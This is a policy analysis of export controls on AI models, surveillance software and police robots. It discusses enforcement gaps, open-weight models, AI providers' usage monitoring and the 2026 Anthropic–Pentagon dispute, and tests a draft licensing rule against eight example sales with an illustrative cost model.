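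These audits covered goods that might help foreign armies. Police technology is probably a low priority for BIS, which focuses on high-risk dual-use goods, emerging technologies and destinations such as Russia. The procedure also works badly for police customers because it involves notifying the host government. That makes sense when the buyer is a private electronics distributor, but when the buyer is the interior ministry, the inspector is asking the ministry to arrange an inspection of itself.

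Penalties are a weak substitute when the product is cheap. Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For software at the price on the Emirati licence, the maximum would always be the fixed amount, which a vendor with large government contracts might treat as a business expense.

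### Why software leaves less to inspect

An officer checking on a machine tool at a factory can read its serial number and see what the workers are making. A missing tool is evidence of diversion. Buyers can still hide a good deal. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia.

Software is harder to track because people can copy it after delivery, as the Landasoft case showed. An inspector can confirm that a model matches the exported version by calculating a digital fingerprint of its weights, but fine-tuning the model changes the fingerprint completely, and a match gives no information about other copies. With surveillance software, whose phones the officers tracked matters more than where the software is, and the only record of that tracking may be a log that the ministry controls and can edit.

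Updates can change a product after officials have approved it. A vendor might get a licence for a system that counts people in a crowd and add face matching six months later. American rules allow some updates without a new licence, but only if they fix errors and do not enhance what the software can do. This line is workable for ordinary programs but much less clear for an AI model, because retraining a model to correct its mistakes on blurred photographs also makes it better at recognising faces.

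Some products also depend on updates, so their sellers, unlike a maker of handcuffs, keep some power over them after the sale. Phone-hacking tools, for example, stop working as phone manufacturers fix the flaws the tools exploit. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that the Serbian authorities had used spyware and phone-extraction tools against journalists and activists, which the government disputes. In February 2025 Cellebrite, the Israeli company that made the extraction tools, stopped the customers concerned from using its products. A licensing authority could require sellers, as a condition of the licence, to keep the ability to cut off customers and to use it when officials ask.

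These controls depend on exporters knowing that the rules apply to them. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI notes that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

### Models that anyone can download

The usual exemption for published technology takes open-weight models out of this system. American law treats software as published if its maker has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Governments had good reasons for the exemption. Requiring a licence to publish restricts speech, as Daniel Bernstein argued when he wanted to release his cipher. Scientists need to share results, and a 1985 directive by President Reagan, still the basis of American policy, keeps unclassified basic research as free of restrictions as possible. Licensing also achieves little when a foreign government can already get the technology for free.

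The exemption made sense for textbooks and research software, but it has an odd effect on strong AI models. Under the Chinese draft catalogue, a company needs a licence to install a private model for one foreign customer, but another company can post an equally strong model online without one, where anyone can download it, including foreign secret police.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to match earlier scores of the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. A control on closed models therefore delays a foreign government's access to a given level of general ability by a few months.

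For most coercive work the delay hardly matters, because the police don't need the best model. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had closed accounts that had used ChatGPT to help debug a program that monitored social media for posts about protests in Western countries, apparently to inform Chinese security services. The program seemed to run on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI could stop helping with the code, but neither it nor Meta could switch the program off. Meta's licence for Llama forbade espionage, but a developer can't see who is running a downloaded copy.

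Governments could require a licence before anyone publishes a strong model. In the United States, that would revive the free speech argument, and it would also burden researchers and small companies that build on open models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The exemption covers the published model file but not what a company builds with it. If a vendor fine-tunes Kimi on police files and sells the result privately, it has not published that product, so a list entry for detention software could still cover it. The largest open models also need racks of advanced chips, which governments already control. A ministry can avoid both limits by using its own programmers and a smaller model.

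### What a remote provider can see and refuse

A company that runs a model on its own servers has the customer's account details and approximate location, and the text of each request and answer. Automated filters look for prohibited uses, and staff can review what the filters flag. The company can then refuse the request or close the account. It can do so whether or not remote access is an export, because it acts under its own contract.

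In October 2025, OpenAI described a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI banned the account, but no licensing officer would have seen the request.

Companies' usage rules go further than export law in some ways. Anthropic's 2025 policy forbade customers to use its models for tracking people's location or communications without consent, for predictive policing, or for designing weapons. Its consent test is close to the one in the working list of coercive functions. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, such as China. BIS suspended much the same ownership test two months later.

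Anthropic could also vary the rules by contract. For example, it let selected government agencies analyse foreign intelligence while keeping its bans on domestic surveillance and on designing or using weapons.

This system of enforcement has obvious weaknesses. The company writes the rules and can change them when a large customer objects. It has no general duty to tell a regulator what it finds, and a customer it rejects can go to a competitor. It also sees less of what some customers do, because some businesses pay for terms under which it doesn't keep their requests, and others reach the model through another company's product.

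### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the American military was using Claude on classified networks when it and Anthropic clashed over limits on the model's use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop them.

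The Pentagon said it had no intention of doing either, but that elected officials and commanders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. It said mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and its own policy covered autonomous weapons. Officials also worried about depending on a company that might object in the middle of an operation. These arguments have considerable merit, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and having to ask a software supplier for permission is a real problem for an army.

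Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the military makes military decisions. But he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology, since agencies can buy Americans' location and browsing records without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Allowing "any lawful use" would therefore permit much of the surveillance the Pentagon said it didn't want. He objected to letting present models choose targets without a person because he considered them too unreliable, and he offered to help the military improve them.

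Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk that day, a label meant mainly for suppliers that foreign adversaries might control. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation under a different law.

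OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said it had kept similar limits by running its models only from the cloud, using its own filters and involving cleared staff. If this works as described, it is a stronger safeguard than a contract term because the company can see a breach.

The episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes that providers will enforce limits on governments. Anthropic refused a powerful customer, but the customer was able to punish it with considerable harm. An American company can refuse a foreign interior ministry more easily, unless its own government wants the sale to go ahead.

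### The strike on Minab

The war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, when the military still had Claude. Commanders were using Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

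In June, Amodei said that a person makes the final decision in such strikes and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026). Anthropic had strong reason to want to know, but the model was running inside another company's system, on a network that Anthropic's ordinary monitoring doesn't reach.

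Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions would clearly have applied, even if the company had seen everything. The weapon was not fully autonomous if an officer approved the target, however little time the officer had to check the software's suggestion. A licence for coercive systems would need to cover such cases, for instance by requiring a tamper-proof log of each recommendation and how long a person spent reviewing it. It would also need to name an inspector who is independent of the operator and has the right to read the log. A government can impose these conditions on a foreign police force that needs a licence, but its own armed forces don't need one.

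## Testing a draft rule on eight cases

A regulator can check particular products against a rule before publishing it. Nobody did this in time for the intrusion software controls. The draft below is an illustration that no government has proposed. It covers software, AI models and robots, including whatever a robot carries, and leaves handcuffs and batons to the existing lists. Under the draft, exporting includes letting someone abroad use a product remotely.

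1. Functions. A listed function is any of these, when an authority does it to a person without consent: identifying the person; tracking their movements, contacts or behaviour; taking private information from their devices or communications; choosing whom to arrest, hold or release; confining the person; or using force on them.
2. Design. An exporter needs a licence for any product that its makers specially designed or modified for a listed function. A general-purpose AI model counts as modified if someone has trained it further for that function, or sells it with instructions and connections for it.
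3. Recipient. An exporter needs a licence to supply a body with powers to arrest, detain, search or use force, or its contractor, with any product that can perform a listed function as delivered or on instructions in ordinary language. This applies if the exporter knows who the customer is, or would know after reasonable inquiries.
4. Notice. The licensing authority may tell an exporter in writing that a particular sale of any product needs a licence. It must name the function that concerns it, and the notice lapses after 180 days.

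The functions clause states the harm, using the six functions from the working list. The design clause covers finished systems with a visible purpose, whoever buys them. The recipient clause covers general products when the police or a security service buys them. The notice clause lets officials act on intelligence that the exporter doesn't have.

The recipient clause does not list countries because, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out, authoritarian practices are not confined to authoritarian states.

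The draft rule includes the words "ordinary language" to distinguish language models from tools like spreadsheets. A spreadsheet can also rank people for detention, but someone has to write the formula first, while a language model needs only a request.

The notice clause resembles one in BIS's 2024 proposal, which is printed in full in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024). Under that proposal, BIS could have sent a notice about "any item subject to the EAR", including the unlisted software that the proposal's main requirement left out. An official who gave notice orally would have had to confirm it in writing within two working days. The proposal had no expiry date for notices, and the draft adds one because of what happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

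### The eight sales

Each of the five middle columns shows whether one test, used alone, would require a licence. The threshold is 10^26 training operations for models, or an existing numerical limit for hardware. The function test applies regardless of who the user is, and the intended-use test depends on whether the seller knows of a coercive use.

| Sale | Threshold | Function | Design purpose | Recipient | Intended use | Draft rule |
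|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language model, used remotely by a police ministry | Only for the strongest models | Unclear | No | Yes | If the ministry explains its plans | Licence |
| The same model, tuned on police files to rank people for detention | Same as the original | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Licence |
| Face-matching door lock for an office | No | Yes | No | No | No | No licence |
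| Software that searches stored video for named people, made for broadcasters and sold to police | No | Yes | No | Yes | If the police explain their plans | Licence |
| Emotion recognition, sold to a call centre and then to interrogators | No | Unclear | No | Interrogators only | Interrogators only | No licence for either |
| Inspection robot for a pipeline operator | Perhaps, for its thermal camera | No | No | No | No | No licence |
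| The same robot with an electric shock launcher, for riot police | Perhaps, for its thermal camera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Licence |
| Ordinary servers for a police ministry | No | No | No | Yes | If the ministry explains its plans | No licence without a notice |

Every test except the threshold gives the same result for the inspection robot, the robot with the launcher and the tuned model. The threshold differs because it measures something unrelated to coercion. In the other five cases, the result depends on which test the drafter relies on.

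### Where the tests disagree

For the remote language model, the outcome depends on whether the provider can recognise that a ministry is behind an account. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes several users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One asked ChatGPT to find out who funded an X account that criticised the government, and another asked it to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information. OpenAI thought the activity looked like individual rather than institutional use, and at least one user may have hidden their location.

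The recipient clause would probably have covered none of these people when they signed up. It works for a ministry that signs a contract, but leaves other users to the provider's own monitoring. That monitoring can be difficult because some requests look harmless. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on covert influence operations, an ordinary editing task apart from the subject.

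The tuned model is easy to classify, but a licensing officer might still struggle with the application. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, Chinese police use DeepSeek and other large models to search huge datasets for suspects and fraud rings. A police officer in Kunshan said in January 2025 that AI had helped resolve 609 telecoms fraud cases and recover more than 32 million yuan for victims. These are police figures, but there is no reason to think that all of this work is repressive. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that public security bodies are also exploring DeepSeek for surveillance and for writing reports. A ministry could therefore truthfully describe the tuned model as an anti-fraud tool. The licensing officer would need to ask what happens to a person with a high score, and whether anyone can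 challenge that score.

The door lock needs a licence only under the function test, and the draft's words "authority" and "without consent" exclude it. If a police force buys the same lock for its headquarters, the recipient clause applies if the police can load their own arrest photographs, but not if the lock can only match people who enrol at the door. An exporter can check which is the case in the product manual.

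The makers of the video search software can show that they built it for television archives, so it would probably pass a test of design purpose. Under the draft rule, a police force needs a licence to buy the software but a broadcaster doesn't. This seems the right result, even though both would be buying the same product.

Emotion recognition exposes a fault in the draft, because software that estimates from a voice whether the speaker is angry or afraid performs none of the six listed functions. The Council of the European Union treats software for "quality services" and "user satisfaction" as commercial, so the call centre's purchase would be outside the EU's cyber-surveillance controls. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, the EU AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.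 A call centre in the EU therefore couldn't use the software on its own staff, though it could probably use it on callers. This ban also doesn't protect a suspect in a police interview, who is neither at work nor in education.

American law may come closer by accident. The entry that covers polygraphs also covers "psychological stress analysis equipment", a term that might include machines that measure fear in a voice. Read literally, it would also cover the call centre's machine.

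The draft needs a seventh function, such as judging the emotions or truthfulness of a person in custody. The words "in custody" would exclude the call centre. With that addition, the recipient clause would cover the sale to interrogators, and the design clause would apply if the vendor retrained the software on recorded interrogations.

The draft is deliberately weaker on servers than BIS's proposal, which would have required a licence for listed computers going to police in embargoed countries. Servers can't perform a listed function until somebody installs software on them, and ministries also use them for payroll. The Council similarly says that people can build interception systems with general-purpose technology, but that mass interception depends on particular software and specialised chips.

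Still, a secret police force needs computers to run the tuned model. The Council lists as a red flag any item that could help "set up, customise or configure" a system with a known record of misuse. Officials can send a notice if they learn that the servers are for such a system, but otherwise the sale goes ahead. A drafter who finds this too risky could require licences for all sales to named police bodies, as the Entity List does, though this would also delay their purchases of payroll computers.

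EU law has better wording than "specially designed" for the robot with the shock launcher. According to the European Commission, the goods that need a licence under the Anti-Torture Regulation include those that present a "material risk" of use for torture, "taking into account their design and technical features". An inspector can judge that risk by examining the launcher, without documents showing what its makers intended. The draft's design clause could use the same words for payloads.

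### The cost of a wider net

The table can't show how often each kind of rule would go wrong, and nobody has measured this. The example below therefore uses invented rates, and only its arithmetic is meant to be reliable.

Suppose companies make 10,000 exports in a year, of which 100 are for coercive use. A broad list covers 90% of the coercive exports and, by mistake, 20% of the other 9,900. That makes 90 + 1,980 = 2,070 licence applications, and 10 coercive exports go ahead without a licence application. A recipient test covers 60% of the coercive exports and 1% of the others. A catch-all based on the seller's knowledge covers 25% of the coercive exports and 0.2% of the others.

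| Invented rule | Coercive exports covered | Harmless exports covered | Applications | Coercive exports missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad list | 90 | 1,980 | 2,070 | 10 |
| Recipient test | 60 | 99 | 159 | 40 |
| Catch-all | 25 | about 20 | about 45 | 75 |

Under the broad list, an officer sees 22 harmless applications for every coercive one. The coercive share rises to more than a third under the recipient test and more than half under the catch-all.

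The best rule depends on how bad it is for a coercive export to go unreviewed. Rules can be compared by counting the combined cost of one application to the company and the officials as one unit, then adding an amount for the harm of each coercive export that nobody reviews.

| Cost of one miss | Broad list | Recipient test | Catch-all | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,080 | 199 | 120 | Catch-all |
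| 10 | 2,170 | 559 | 795 | Recipient test |
| 50 | 2,570 | 2,159 | 3,795 | Recipient test |
| 100 | 3,070 | 4,159 | 7,545 | Broad list |

Moving from the catch-all to the recipient test adds 114 applications and prevents 35 misses, so it is worth doing if a miss is worse than about 3.3 extra applications. Moving from the recipient test to the broad list adds another 1,911 applications and prevents only 30 more misses, so it is worth doing only if a miss is worse than about 64 extra applications.

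BIS's paperwork estimate for its 2021 cyber rule works out to roughly $15 an application. At that price, the 64 applications would cost about $1,000, so the broad list is better if preventing one unreviewed coercive export is worth more than that. If lawyers and delays bring the cost to $5,000 an application (an invented figure), the break-even point is about $320,000. Much of the disagreement between exporters and rights groups could be about the cost per application.

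The example also assumes that officials refuse every coercive export they see. If they refuse only half, each extra application achieves half as much, and the break-even point between the recipient test and the broad list doubles to about 127. Refusals are rare in practice. In 2024 EU countries issued 293 authorisations for cyber-surveillance items and 13 refusals, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They had issued 20 refusals the year before. Some applicants may have deserved approval, and some coercive sales probably never reached an official, so the figures don't give a failure rate. But they suggest that a government with lenient officials should tighten its refusal policy before it lengthens its list.

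If a sale needs a licence under either the recipient test or the catch-all, and the two rules' errors are unrelated, together they cover 70 coercive exports with about 189 applications. That is 10 more coercive exports than the recipient test covers alone, for about 30 more applications. Treating the errors as unrelated is generous, because sellers who know what a customer plans are often dealing with an obvious police customer, whom the recipient test already covers.

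A bigger weakness is that the example treats all misses as equally harmful. The 40 sales that escape a recipient test would include sales through front companies, and buyers who hide their identity are probably the most likely to misuse the technology. A regulator who suspects this should give more weight to a miss under the recipient test than to a miss under the list, which moves the break-even point towards the list.

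### Signs that a rule is failing

Once a rule is in force, the regulator can replace the invented rates with counts. Four developments should cause concern, though each can have an innocent explanation.

Multiplying exemptions can be a sign that a rule is too broad. Some exemptions repair a rule, as the 2017 exemption for reporting software flaws did. But when most of the trade moves under standing permissions, the control list probably covers much more than officials want to examine. EU countries recorded 133,470 authorisations and notifications for dual-use trade in 2024, and about 85% of them came under general authorisations. By value, however, licences granted to particular exporters covered most of the €77.6 billion total. General authorisations may be a sensible way to handle low-risk trade in machine tools. But if a similar share of sales were exempt under a rule on coercive technology,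 that would suggest the functions clause was too broad.

Companies may also redesign products to fit the rule. After BIS limited the computing power that data centres can supply to Chinese customers, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to assess whether to separate the computing that serves those customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and separation may make the rule easier to enforce. A redesign becomes a warning sign when the new product serves the same coercive purpose. Under the draft, officials should look out for vendors who sell the police a face-matching program and the connection to a camera network under separate contracts, or who move the instructions for ranking suspects from the product into a training course.

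Officials may start to rely on letters. The clearest example is the US control on model weights, which the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that the legal powers behind the control remained, and that officials used them for the June 2026 letter. A few letters in a new field are reasonable, but if the authority keeps renewing notices for the same kind of product, it is applying an unpublished rule that other companies can't follow. Under the draft, the authority could report each year how many notices it renewed and how many it turned into public entries.

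A lack of licence applications is perhaps the hardest sign to interpret. EU countries received 320 applications for cyber-surveillance items in 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Of these, 233 were for interception systems, 46 for monitoring software, 18 for intrusion software and none for forensic and investigative tools, such as those that extract data from phones. Yet police forces do buy such tools, as the Serbian case showed.

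The zero might mean that European companies don't make many of these products, that exporters classify them under another entry, or that exporters don't know they need a licence. A regulator can find out by comparing the licence records with foreign police tenders and vendors' trade-fair catalogues. If a foreign police force announces that it has bought a product from a European company and no application exists, either the entry is badly worded or the company has broken the law.
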